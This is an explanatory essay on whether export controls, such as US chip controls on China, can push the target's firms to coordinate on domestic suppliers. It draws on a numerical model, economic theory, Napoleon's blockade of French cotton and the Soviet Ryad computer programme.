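# When Technology Denial Solves a Rival's Coordination Problem

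## What is the coordination problem that denial may solve?

Technology denial is any measure by which one state stops another from getting a technology, such as an export control, an arms embargo or a refused licence. Governments use it to keep a rival weaker than it would otherwise be. Since the United States began cutting China off from advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, several analysts have argued that denial can also help the target country by pushing its firms to buy from one another, which its government had long tried to get them to do with little success.

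### A choice between two machines

A Chinese chipmaker fitting out a production line in 2016 would need etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon wafers. It could buy them from two American firms, Lam Research and Applied Materials, whose machines already ran day and night in the world's leading factories. A Chinese toolmaker might offer a cheaper machine with hardly any record in volume production.

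The chipmaker buys American tools for good reason. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin it. Qualifying a new etching tool on a leading-edge line takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools* (2026). During that time, engineers have to confirm that the machine sheds no particles onto the wafers, gives consistent results over time, and keeps up its pace under sustained use. If the trial fails, the factory has lost wafers and months of line time, while a competitor that bought American tools has lost neither. If it succeeds, the toolmaker can sell the improved machine to that competitor as well. The first buyer therefore bears most of the expense of improving the machine, and later buyers benefit almost for free.

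Chinese factories seem to have reasoned this way. A former employee of Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, told Reuters in December 2025 that factories like those of SMIC, the country's most advanced chipmaker, used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" (Reuters, via Daily Sabah).

This is nearly fatal for the toolmaker, which can build a prototype in its own workshop but cannot learn there how the machine behaves after months of continuous production. In *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes that Chinese toolmakers cannot learn to make good products without long experience in working factories, and cannot get that experience because few factories want their current products. Subsidies let them compete on price,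 Allen notes, but their foreign competitors' machines already work. People in the industry told Allen that some Chinese factories ran foreign and domestic machines side by side with the same workers, who then advised the domestic toolmaker on what to change.

Firms face a coordination problem when all would gain if all switched to domestic suppliers, but none gains by switching alone. In 2016 a firm plainly had nothing to gain by switching alone, but it is less clear that all would have gained by switching together. While American machines stayed on sale, the Chinese state had the most to gain from a general switch, because it wanted independence. A chipmaker would mainly have gained insurance against losing its foreign suppliers, and that risk probably looked remote.

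The risk of losing American parts stopped looking remote in April 2018, when the United States barred ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American chips. ZTE had sold equipment to Iran in breach of sanctions and then violated the settlement. Allen recounts that production halted and the company came close to bankruptcy before President Trump stepped in at Xi Jinping's request. After that, any Chinese firm that depended on American parts had to consider that it might lose them at short notice, so a domestic supplier had some value even if its goods were worse. Denial may therefore have given firms a reason to want what the state wanted, and also given each firm grounds to expect that the others would act too.

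### Who makes chips, and how a control reaches them

Nvidia and AMD in the United States design the best-known AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. In China, Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon and younger firms such as Biren and Moore Threads also design them. Most chip designers own no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, which makes other companies' chips for a fee in its factories, or "fabs". TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC is its main Chinese counterpart. Memory makers such as South Korea's Samsung and China's YMTC run fabs for their own products.

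The fabs in turn buy chipmaking tools. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern, deposition machines lay down thin films, etching machines cut material away, and inspection machines detect faults. Firms in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea make the vast majority of the tools sold worldwide. ASML, a Dutch company, has been the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. The etching-machine problem can arise at each link in this chain. For example, an AI developer choosing between an Nvidia chip and a Huawei chip is in much the same position as the chipmaker was in 2016.

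Training a large AI model takes so much arithmetic that developers link thousands of accelerators and run them for weeks or months. They need more accelerators to serve the finished model to users. A developer short of computing capacity, or compute, has to train smaller models, wait longer or turn customers away. Whoever controls the supply of accelerators therefore has some control over the pace of AI development. Chipmaking tools matter because a country cut off from foreign accelerators needs them to make its own.

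An export control is a rule that forbids sellers to send specified goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips and decides on licence applications. It may review an application under a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or case by case, weighing each sale. In January 2026, BIS moved certain AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with tight conditions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which sellers may send controlled goods only with a licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, American controls also apply to goods that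 other countries make with American software or machinery, so a foundry in Taiwan must turn away certain Chinese designs.

The export controls at the centre of the current debate date from 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says they are meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Unlike earlier rules, which mostly targeted military uses or named companies, they applied to China as a whole. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS, Washington meant to block China's access to high-end chips, the software and tools it could use to make them, and the components it could use to build the tools. Japan and the Netherlands announced related controls in March 2023. Washington has since tightened the US controls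 several times, most recently on 16 November 2026, when a new BIS rule restricted remote access to advanced computing and set stricter terms for foundries.

### The claim

The same three CSIS authors give the fullest current statement of the idea in a later article, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell 2026). They write that Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. The controls added the prospect of losing foreign chips altogether. They argue that the controls are "coordinating customer demand and utilization within China" with the output and product plans of Chinese suppliers. Their evidence includes the rise in domestic firms' share of China's tool market from 10–15 per cent before the tightening to about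 35 per cent in 2025.

While the American machine is on sale, any chipmaker that tries the domestic one is at a disadvantage against those that do not. An export control removes, or threatens to remove, the American machine for all of them at once, so the disadvantage shrinks or vanishes. Chipmakers then order domestic machines and give up production time to test them. Toolmakers get production data and can plan their next machine around customers they know they will have. That machine is better, which makes the next order easier to justify.

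The threat of a ban may turn buyers away from American suppliers as much as a ban itself. An American semiconductor executive told Allen that Washington's actions were "plenty frightening to persuade Chinese firms that they should avoid buying American" unless they had to, without any order from Beijing. Foreign firms with factories in China may respond the same way. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating etching tools from the Chinese firm AMEC for their Chinese plants, as a hedge against tighter American rules. Both companies denied having tested the tools for use in China.

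The idea predates the 2022 controls. Dan Wang argued in *China's Sputnik Moment* (2021) that private companies had produced most of China's technological success while their interests often diverged from the state's, and that American sanctions then forced them off American technology. His claim is more about interests than coordination, though the two are compatible. Weeks before the October 2022 rules, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher gave a different but also common warning in *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), that limits on sales of older tools would hurt American suppliers and might not much impair Chinese innovation. Controls could fail in that way without bringing Chinese buyers and suppliers closer together.

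One reason to doubt the CSIS claim is that China's push for self-sufficiency predates the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces it to a state plan of 2006 and notes that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. Noon (2024), in *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*, treats the worry about provoking China as moot for much the same reason. This history weakens the case that the controls caused China's ambition or spending, but it does less to weaken the coordination claim, which holds that ambition and money were already there and customers were missing.

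Allen raises a harder problem, which is that a tool is nearly useless by itself because only a complete set can produce a finished chip. Before October 2022, a Chinese fab could use a domestic etching machine with a Dutch lithography machine and improve one step at a time. For advanced chips, the controls take away the Dutch machine too, so domestic firms must overcome every technical barrier before any of them can profit. Denial therefore helps a domestic toolmaker by removing foreign competitors, but hurts it by removing the foreign products its tool has to work with.

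The original problem remains. In May 2026 Richard Chang, SMIC's founder, and Gerald Yin, the head of AMEC, appeared together on Chinese state television to ask fabs to try domestic tools on working lines, starting with batches of up to 100 wafers. Tom's Hardware reported Yin's complaint that Chinese customers still turned to foreign tools out of habit. The toolmakers also show little sign of dividing the work among themselves. Dozens of firms now make near-identical equipment for every step of the process, according to a Chinese industry association official cited in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026).

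### Alignment, localisation, parity and backfire

Much of the quarrel over export controls comes from running four outcomes together.

Alignment means that the target's buyers and suppliers commit to one another through orders, shared testing, common standards or joint plans. By May 2021, for example, YMTC had kept more than 800 staff working for two years to replace American suppliers and had formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

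Localisation is the replacement of foreign products with domestic ones, measured as the domestic share of purchases. Of the four, it is the easiest to count and to misread. The share rises when imports fall, even if domestic firms sell no more than before, and when a government requires domestic purchases. Chinese regulators now expect chipmakers to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, with exceptions for shortages and advanced production lines, and The Decoder reports that manufacturers are choosing domestic suppliers even where foreign tools are still on sale. A fab can meet such a quota without giving its suppliers any useful information.

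Technical parity means the domestic product does the job as well as the best foreign one, at a comparable speed, yield (the share of working chips) and cost. Localisation can come well before parity. Beijing, for example, has reportedly directed companies to buy domestic chips and tools that are less advanced than the foreign alternatives. Parity also has to be judged product by product, because a country may be close to it in etching but many years behind in lithography.

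Denial backfires when it leaves the target stronger, over the period that matters, than it would have been otherwise. Judging this requires estimating what would have happened without the denial and choosing a period, since a control might weaken a country for five years but strengthen it over twenty. Rising orders, rising domestic shares and parity in some products do not establish backfire, because they might all have happened anyway, or the target might have spent more on them than it gained.

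The BIS rule of November 2026 shows how alignment can occur without backfire. Within days, Biren said it had replaced the affected components and services with domestic or in-house ones, and two other Chinese chip designers, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, pointed to their partnerships with domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The companies made these statements while share prices were falling, but the statements do describe alignment. Industry insiders warned in the same article that the rule could disrupt China's supply of AI chips in the short term. If it does, Chinese designers and foundries will work together more closely but produce fewer chips than they would have without the rule.

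Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, estimates how far the compute installed in the United States would exceed the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030 under two American policies. The first, a transactional policy, lets Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies. The second strictly enforces controls on chips and remote access.

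| American policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese factories would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves China further behind in 2030, as each column of the table shows, and denial does not backfire by then. The coordination claim, however, is that denial makes those factories grow faster. If strict enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the right comparison would be between the top left of the table and the bottom right, and the American lead is five times in both. On these numbers, even a very strong coordination effect would only cancel the effect of denial by 2030. China would have about as much compute relative to the United States as under the transactional policy, but more of it would come from its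 own factories and less from American companies that Washington could order to stop.

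## How can being cut off make firms buy from one another?

### Ten buyers and two machines

Suppose ten chipmakers each need an etching machine and can buy it abroad or at home. The foreign machine is worth 100 to each of them, whatever the others do. The domestic machine is worth 60 + 6n, where n is the number of firms that use it, including the one deciding. The numbers are illustrative.

A firm that switches alone gives up 100 and gets 66. If all ten switch, each gets 120. "Nobody switches" and "everybody switches" are both stable outcomes, or equilibria, because a lone switcher loses 34 and a firm that alone goes back to the foreign machine loses 20. A firm gains by switching only once six others have, because a seventh user gets 102 and a sixth only 96. So if a government talks four firms into buying domestic machines, they will go back to the foreign supplier as soon as the pressure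 eases.

Now a foreign government bans the sale. The chipmakers can still find smuggled or second-hand machines, but the manufacturer's engineers won't service them, so the value of the foreign option falls to 65. A lone buyer gets 66 from the domestic machine, so it switches without waiting for anyone. The second gets 72, and the value rises to 120 as the rest follow. If the ban then ends, all ten stay with the domestic machine, because any firm that switched back alone would get 100 instead of 120.

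Firms stay with the domestic machine only if the ban has lasted long enough. If it ends when six firms use the domestic machine, that machine is worth 96 to them, less than the foreign machine's 100, and all six go back. With seven users it is worth 102, and the other three firms join them. The foreign supplier can still win all ten back by offering four of them, in turn, discounts of just over 20, 14, 8 and 2, after which the remaining six return at full price. Everyone also returns if the foreign machine has improved during the ban and is now worth more than 120.

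Many denials are partial. Suppose a weakened foreign machine worth 80 stays on sale, much as Washington made it possible in January 2026 for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China while withholding better ones. A firm now switches only if three others already have. The coordination problem remains, but the target's government has to persuade three firms instead of six.

Fear of a cut-off may also make firms switch to the domestic machine while the foreign one is still freely on sale. Suppose a later cut-off would leave a firm that had bought foreign with only 20 instead of 100, because its machines would run out of spare parts. If the firm puts the probability of a cut-off at p, it expects 100 − 80p from the foreign machine. That falls below the 66 it would get from the domestic one when p exceeds 42.5 per cent, which is a high threshold. But each firm that switches lowers the threshold for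 the next by 7.5 points, so once three have switched, a 20 per cent risk is about enough. If a government programme gets the first few firms to switch, a modest risk of a cut-off can therefore persuade the rest. However, firms may instead stockpile foreign machines before a ban, which this calculation ignores and which brings the domestic supplier no orders.

In the last variation the domestic machine improves more slowly with use and is worth 60 + 3n when n firms use it. Under the ban a lone user gets 63, less than the 65 from a smuggled machine, so two firms have to switch together. The rest then follow, and the value reaches 90. When the ban ends, all ten go back to the foreign machine at 100. They never had a coordination problem for the ban to solve, because switching together while the foreign machine was available would have left them all worse off.

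In both this case and the earlier one, orders move to the domestic supplier and its market share rises to 100 per cent. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell the two apart until the ban ends and buyers can choose again.

Even the good outcome begins with years of losses. Suppose learning is slow and one firm switches each year. Without the ban, the ten firms would get a total of 1,000 every year. In the first year of the ban they get 651, and the yearly total does not pass 1,000 until the ninth year. By then they have lost 1,756 in all. Once all ten have switched, they gain only 200 a year, so they don't make up the loss until year 18, and for the first seventeen years the ban produces alignment without backfire.

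### What makes the domestic product better as more firms use it

The 6 in the formula stands for several things that have to happen in a real industry, and each of them can fail.

The domestic supplier first needs orders it can count on, so that it can hire engineers and build ahead of demand. Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, treated the risk of not selling as a cost, so a more certain market makes production cheaper. A ban provides that certainty as long as suppliers expect it to last. If they think it may end next year, they will hesitate to build a factory. But if customers have to buy a supplier's machines regardless of quality, the supplier loses little by shipping bad ones.

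Next, the toolmaker needs feedback from the factory, so the chipmaker's engineers must record faults and report them. Those reports may reveal how the production line works, and the toolmaker also serves the chipmaker's competitors. A ban gives the chipmaker a reason to test the machine but no reason to share the results. Similarly, Feenstra and Taylor argue in their economics textbook that semiconductor firms copy one another's successful innovations, so each has little incentive to invest in learning by producing more today.

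Unit costs fall as the supplier spreads its development spending over more machines and its workers gain practice. This step fails when too many suppliers divide the orders. If the ten chipmakers split evenly between two domestic toolmakers whose users learn nothing from each other, each toolmaker's machine has five users and is worth 90. A smuggled foreign machine is worth 65, so all ten chipmakers buy domestic machines during the ban, but both groups return to foreign machines when it ends. China's dozens of near-identical toolmakers could produce this result on a larger scale.

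Shared software and standards can limit the damage from such a split, because work done for one supplier's product then also helps users of another's. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) shows that a model of consumers who benefit from one another's purchases also describes firms buying inputs. Firms benefit through compatibility, common technical standards and a pool of specialised services. But a supplier that hopes to win the whole market has reason not to share its software, even during a ban.

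Finally, the supplier's own suppliers have to invest. An AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers were already producing an older generation, HBM2, and had announced plans to ship the next, HBM3, by 2026. Before investing, a memory maker needs to believe that Chinese accelerators will sell, while an accelerator designer needs to believe that the memory will arrive. The coordination problem has moved one step up the supply chain, and the denying country may control that step too.

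### The big push and the infant industry

Economists have argued about similar problems since the 1940s, mostly in poor countries. Rosenstein-Rodan imagined 20,000 unemployed farm workers put to work in one large shoe factory. The factory fails because the workers will not spend all their wages on shoes. If a million workers move into a range of industries that make what workers buy, the industries create a market for one another. He concluded that a single large trust should plan these industries together. Later economists called this simultaneous investment a "big push".

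Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, found that a push works only if a firm that loses money by modernising first still makes it more attractive for others to follow. Doing business with each other does not guarantee this. In their simplest model, a modern factory helps other industries only through the profits its owners spend, so a factory that loses money shrinks everyone else's market. If the first firm cannot profit from modernising, the second has even less reason to try, and there is no better equilibrium for the economy to move to.

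Their examples include a factory that pays higher wages and one that helps cover the fixed cost of a railway. A chipmaker testing a domestic machine meets the condition if the toolmaker learns something from the ruined wafers that benefits later customers. If the chipmaker runs the machine badly or keeps the results secret, its loss doesn't help those customers. So the case for a coordination effect depends much more on feedback than on the number of machines sold.

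Economies with two equilibria may be rarer than the theory suggests. Buera, Hopenhayn and colleagues (2020), in *Big Push in Distorted Economies*, built a model in which each firm gains more from a new technology when more firms adopt it. Coordination can fail in this model, but small policy distortions can have large effects even when there is only one equilibrium. After comparing the model with American and Indian data, Hopenhayn (2023) concluded that multiple equilibria do not explain development in general, though they are possible in highly distorted economies. An abrupt rise in domestic orders after an export control is therefore weak evidence that firms had been waiting for one another. They may instead have responded strongly to a change in what they could buy.

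Under the older and simpler infant-industry argument, a young industry may need temporary shelter from foreign competitors while it learns. *When and How Should Infant Industries Be Protected?* (Melitz, 2005) sets out the two conditions economists usually attach to this argument. John Stuart Mill's condition is that the industry must eventually survive without protection, and Charles Bastable's is that its benefits must exceed the cost of the protection. The ten chipmakers with the better machine meet Mill's condition as soon as seven have switched. They meet Bastable's only in year 18, or later if they value near gains above distant ones. With the 60 + 3n machine, they meet neither condition.

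Melitz also compares quotas, which limit the quantity of imports, with tariffs. A quota has the advantage that its protection falls as the domestic industry improves, without anyone having to adjust it. In some cases it is better for the importing country even when the exporter administers the limit and the importer collects no revenue. An export control is also a limit that the exporter administers. But Melitz's planner sets the limit to benefit the importing country, while a state practising denial sets it to harm that country and may cut off goods that the young industry needs.

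### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

This is hard to test because governments usually protect industries they have reason to expect will grow. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found a case where protection came about largely by accident of war, and the study remains the best-identified historical test.

British inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century. France started with a similar cotton industry but fell far behind. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies to Britain's 18,000. According to Juhász's 2015 working paper, the French state hired foreign machine builders, employed industrial spies and subsidised entrepreneurs. Britain practised technology denial in the strict sense by banning the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. But it kept selling yarn and cloth, and French spinners blamed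 that competition for their troubles. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

In 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods. Smuggling continued, but it shifted mostly to the south, where Britain controlled the Mediterranean and a Spanish revolt against French rule opened a land route. Goods bound for northern France, once a short trip from Britain, now took a long and costly route, while the cost of reaching southern France changed much less. Juhász reconstructed the routes from a London shipping newspaper, worked out the cheapest path from London to each French department, or administrative district, and compared the growth of spinning in 88 departments between 1803 and 1812. Military events had moved the routes, so a department's protection from British competition did not depend on how promising its cotton industry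 looked.

Spinning capacity in the French Empire rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and it rose most where British goods had become hardest to get. Predicted growth was higher in a department at the 75th percentile of the rise in trade costs than in one at the 25th, by about as much as the average department's entire capacity in 1812. Wool and leather, which depended less on trade with Britain and had no comparable new technology, showed no such pattern. In the first war years, for which records of individual firms survive, new firms accounted for most of the growth.

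The advantage outlasted the war. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Firms in those departments also produced more per worker in 1840. Industrial value added per head was higher in 1860, but Juhász found no clear effect from 1896 onwards.

Britain and France put up tariffs against each other after the wars, so the survival of French spinners at home does not show that they could match British prices. Juhász therefore looked at exports. France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, and by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5 per cent of its exports. The exports make it likely that some firms had become competitive, but the figures cover the whole country, so they lack the regional comparison that makes the rest of the study persuasive. Mills in the south stagnated or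 went bankrupt while the north grew, and the regional comparison does not measure what France as a whole gained.

The study shows that losing a foreign competitor for a few years can permanently change where an industry grows. It does not show whether weavers and spinners shared information or made commitments to each other. French spinners could also still buy raw cotton, although the blockade made it more expensive, and Juhász stresses that much of the Empire already had what mechanised spinning required. Under technology denial, by contrast, a chipmaker cut off from lithography machines cannot replace them by paying more.

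Juhász has also warned against using her result to argue for protection today. According to the American Economic Association (2017), she thinks multinational firms can now move technology and people across borders so easily that countries may catch up faster without protection. But technology denial is meant to stop that movement. Where it succeeds, the target is closer to the position of Napoleonic France, with both the benefits and the harms of being cut off.

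### What models of export controls predict

The models closest to the present dispute disagree, largely because they assume different mechanisms. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) starts from Japan's 2019 restrictions on chipmaking materials for South Korea. In the model, one foreign supplier dominates, and weaker firms could enter if a buyer helped pay for the investment. In normal times none enters, because the dominant firm can always undercut a newcomer. A ban prevents this, so the buyer pays to bring in a new supplier and adapts its production to the newcomer's inferior material. When the ban ends, that money is already spent, so the old supplier has to offer a better price than before to win the buyer back.

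In Park's account, persistence thus requires no coordination problem, since one buyer and one newcomer are enough. The newcomer must already be good enough to be worth the investment. It may come from a third country, in which case the target escapes the ban without building its own industry.

*Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) puts more weight on what the target loses. In its model, countries learn from the goods they import, and American export controls add a cost of 30 or 100 per cent to six groups of goods with both civilian and military uses. At 30 per cent, research spending rises clearly in three of the six Chinese sectors, hardly moves in two and falls in computers and electronics. Technology declines in five of the six, because the extra research does not make up for the knowledge that used to arrive with imports. Computers and electronics do worst. At 100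 per cent, research in that sector falls by 2.5 per cent and the level of technology by 4.6 per cent. China's real income drops by 0.39 per cent under the milder controls, only slightly less than the 0.42 per cent it would lose if Chinese research did not respond at all.

This is the strongest quantitative evidence here against backfire, but it cannot settle the coordination question. Firms in the model set their research spending according to expected profits. The model doesn't include suppliers improving because customers test their products, or buyers waiting for one another, so it cannot produce the jump from 66 to 120. Its sectors are also so broad that a gain in etching machines could go undetected.

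In Bai, Jin and Lu's *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy*, a government that wants its rival to innovate less has to lower the profits that the rival's firms expect from innovation. In the one-sector case, the best plan uses export taxes to make goods expensive for the rival now and relatively cheaper later, so that its firms produce today and invest less for tomorrow. By the same logic, controls that everyone expects to tighten are badly timed, because they lead the rival's suppliers to expect a bigger captive market. The export-tax plan also works only if the government can bind itself to it, because it will later be tempted to raise the tax again.

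*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another model, by Yoon and colleagues, in which moderately strict controls work best. Controls that are too strict can speed up the rival's own innovation, while controls that are too lenient invite persistent evasion. In the ten-buyer model, too, a foreign product worth 80 leaves the coordination problem in place, while one worth 65 removes it. But a state that sells the better product also gives its rival the benefit of using it.

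### Could a government close its own market?

If losing the foreign machine helps, the target's government could ban or tax it. A tariff of 35 makes the foreign machine worth 65 to a buyer, as denial did, and the treasury keeps the revenue. A subsidy would also work. If one firm switches each year, the government has to cover the difference between the domestic machine's value and 100 for six years, at a total cost of 294. Firms that have not yet switched keep using foreign machines at full value. The country recovers its outlay in year ten, eight years sooner than under denial.

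Unlike denial, self-imposed protection also lets the government choose what to keep out. It can shelter the makers of etching machines and still let chipmakers buy Dutch lithography. Hashimzade and Sun's model gives some support for this selective approach. When users benefit strongly from one another's purchases, and the foreign and domestic goods are complements or only weak substitutes, it may be best to subsidise imports of the foreign good. Rosenstein-Rodan likewise favoured industrialising with foreign capital and trade over self-sufficiency, which he expected to be slow and to require heavy sacrifices.

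The coordinator does not have to be a ministry. In Hellmann's (1996) model, a bank with enough market power starts a big push by organising the investments of a critical mass of firms. Postwar Japan itself chose to keep many foreign products out.

In theory, a government should rarely need a foreign cutoff to solve its coordination problem, but it has to know which product deserves support and refuse exemptions. A subsidy for the 60 + 3n machine would never end, because even with ten users each firm would need 10 a year to keep using it. Exemptions are hard to refuse because every chipmaker would like its competitors to test the domestic machine while it keeps the foreign one, and each can argue that its own production line is too important to risk. China's quota for domestic equipment already allows some exemptions. If firms expect exemptions, they wait for them, and n stays low.

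Technology denial is harder for firms to escape than a domestic purchase quota. A Chinese chipmaker can ask Beijing to excuse it from a quota, but Beijing can't exempt it from an American ban. Preventing such exemptions may be the one thing a foreign government does better than the target's own, but the ban also deprives the target of goods its government would have chosen to keep.

The two policies can also reinforce each other. *Who Starts the Trade War?* (Wang and Zhou, 2020) models a richer country that bans exports of an essential input and a poorer one that responds by restricting imports and admitting foreign firms only if they hand over technology. Under the paper's assumptions, neither country can do better by changing its policy alone. The poorer country is better off responding this way than submitting to the ban, but worse off than if neither country had intervened. If the richer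 country then also shuts out the poorer country's manufactured goods, a larger home market makes the poorer country less likely to give way.

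## Did the Western embargo unite Soviet computing?

The Soviet government could close its market to foreign computers without a foreign embargo. It controlled foreign trade and hard currency, owned the factories that built computers, and could tell most of the organisations that used them what to buy. Even so, its computer industry was fragmented. In December 1967, the government ordered the industry to build one family of compatible machines, which became the Unified System, or Ryad ("series"). If the embargo led to this order, it did so only after Western export controls had been in place for eighteen years.

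### Soviet computers before 1967

The Soviet Union's first stored-program electronic computer began operating in 1951, less than a year after its American counterpart, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. Several Soviet design groups then developed separate lines of computers. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow designed the BESM machines for scientific calculation, while groups in Penza, Minsk and Yerevan developed the Ural, Minsk and Nairi lines. Programs written for one line generally would not run on another, so users had to write much of their own software and could seldom share it.

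Those users also had little contact with the people who designed their machines. American firms like IBM worked closely with their customers, but OTA found almost nothing of the kind in the Soviet Union. Secrecy made this worse. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a history of Soviet technology policy in the 1960s, cites an engineer who defected in 1966 and described specialists so afraid of revealing a secret that they kept quiet even about unclassified work.

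By the mid-1960s economic planners wanted computers for record-keeping and data processing. They needed a series in which a customer could move up to a larger machine and keep the same programs. IBM's System/360, which appeared in 1965, was such a series, and Soviet designers tried to produce their own that year. The instrument-building ministry also tried to copy the System/360's architecture (the instructions and data formats that programs rely on) in a project called ASVT, and East Germany did the same with its R-21. Both attempts failed because the available components were not good enough, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980).

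### What CoCom let through

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. It was formed in November 1949 and by 1953 included Japan and most of NATO, though no treaty required members to comply. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the chapter on CoCom in OTA's study, explains that members kept a list of embargoed civilian goods, including computers, that had military uses. A government whose firm wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which every member had to approve.

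CoCom usually approved requests for exceptions to the embargo. In 1977 it considered 1,087 requests and refused 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Computers made up 63 per cent of the value of the approved exceptions. These figures probably make the embargo look laxer than it was, since firms had little reason to apply for sales they expected CoCom to refuse. OTA notes that the prohibited computers were often the ones the Soviet Union most wanted.

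The US government was much more willing to allow the sale of computers than of the means to make them. Before CoCom reviewed its computer rules in 1974, the government decided to quadruple the maximum processing rate for computers that could go through a simplified export procedure. The seller's staff would have to visit the more powerful machines every month to check that they were still being used for the approved work. But the government continued to restrict design know-how, production plants, specialised programs and the technology for high-speed memories and electronic components. The CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) reproduces the order setting out this policy.

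OTA reports an estimate that Western firms sold the Soviet Union about $150 million worth of computers between 1972 and 1977, though several industry experts thought this was too low. OTA knew of only one plant order, for a Japanese factory to make computer memories.

### The decision to follow IBM

The resolution of 30 December 1967 set up a programme to produce compatible computers for the whole economy. It also acknowledged that this would require foreign equipment, and it shifted effort away from domestic research. The historian Anne Fitzpatrick calls it the "make-or-take" decision. Its supporters wanted results quickly and cheaply. Premier Alexei Kosygin had told the 1966 party congress that buying patent rights abroad would save hundreds of millions of roubles on research.

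Officials disagreed for some time about which foreign design to follow. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister in the radio industry ministry, which led Ryad, held talks in 1966 with Siemens of West Germany and ICL of Britain. IBM was unwilling to collaborate, but the Council of Ministers preferred its design. The CIA dates the final choice to 1969.

Lebedev opposed importing technology because he believed the Soviet Union should find its own way in computing. Cappiello writes that the armed forces saw foreign models as both a security risk and a humiliation. Sulim expected domestic development to decline once imports began, and he warned that the System/360 was already obsolete. He lost the argument and resigned in 1970, and later said that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". But nobody knows how well an original Soviet series would have done with the same components that had caused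 ASVT to fail.

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969 through an international commission, and Romania and Cuba followed in 1973. The countries divided the models among themselves, but the CIA found that they followed the common design very unevenly.

| First-generation model | Country | Relation to IBM's System/360 |
|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | Hungary | Incompatible; used a French design under licence |
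| ES-1020 | Soviet Union, with a Bulgarian version | Same instructions, but Hungarians failed to run an IBM program on it |
| ES-1021 | Czechoslovakia | Part of the instruction set only |
| ES-1030 | Soviet Union; Poland built an improved model, the ES-1032 | Same instructions, different circuits |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | Ran an unmodified IBM operating system |
| ES-1050 | Soviet Union | Same instructions, but a radically different circuit design that overheated |

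### How far did the embargo drive the choice?

Western controls were loosening when the Soviet government made its decision. By 1967 IBM had sold computers to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and was planning to sell a System/360 to East Germany. Cappiello notes that the Soviet resolution came within months of an American decision to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. She argues that the Soviet government turned to foreign models because it expected to be able to buy more of them, which is nearly the opposite of the coordination claim. She infers the link between the two decisions mainly from their timing, and Soviet planners had already wanted a compatible series in 1966. Still, the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that a tightening embargo left them no choice.

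CIA analysts thought the Soviet government chose IBM's architecture partly for the large amount of software and design information that came with it, but even more because the government wanted to avoid risk. The System/360 had proved itself, and several other Western manufacturers had already built successful computers on the same architecture. No embargo kept those manufacturers from IBM's products, so the architecture's appeal did not depend on an embargo.

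The embargo probably had more influence on how the bloc obtained the architecture. A licence from Siemens or ICL might have brought Western engineers to Soviet factories, but approval under CoCom's rules was at best uncertain. IBM's own reluctance was another obstacle. The Soviets later sought a blanket licence for the software of IBM's next series, the System/370, but failed to get one. OTA lists both commercial interests and export controls as reasons why so little manufacturing technology reached the Soviet Union, and their effects are difficult to separate.

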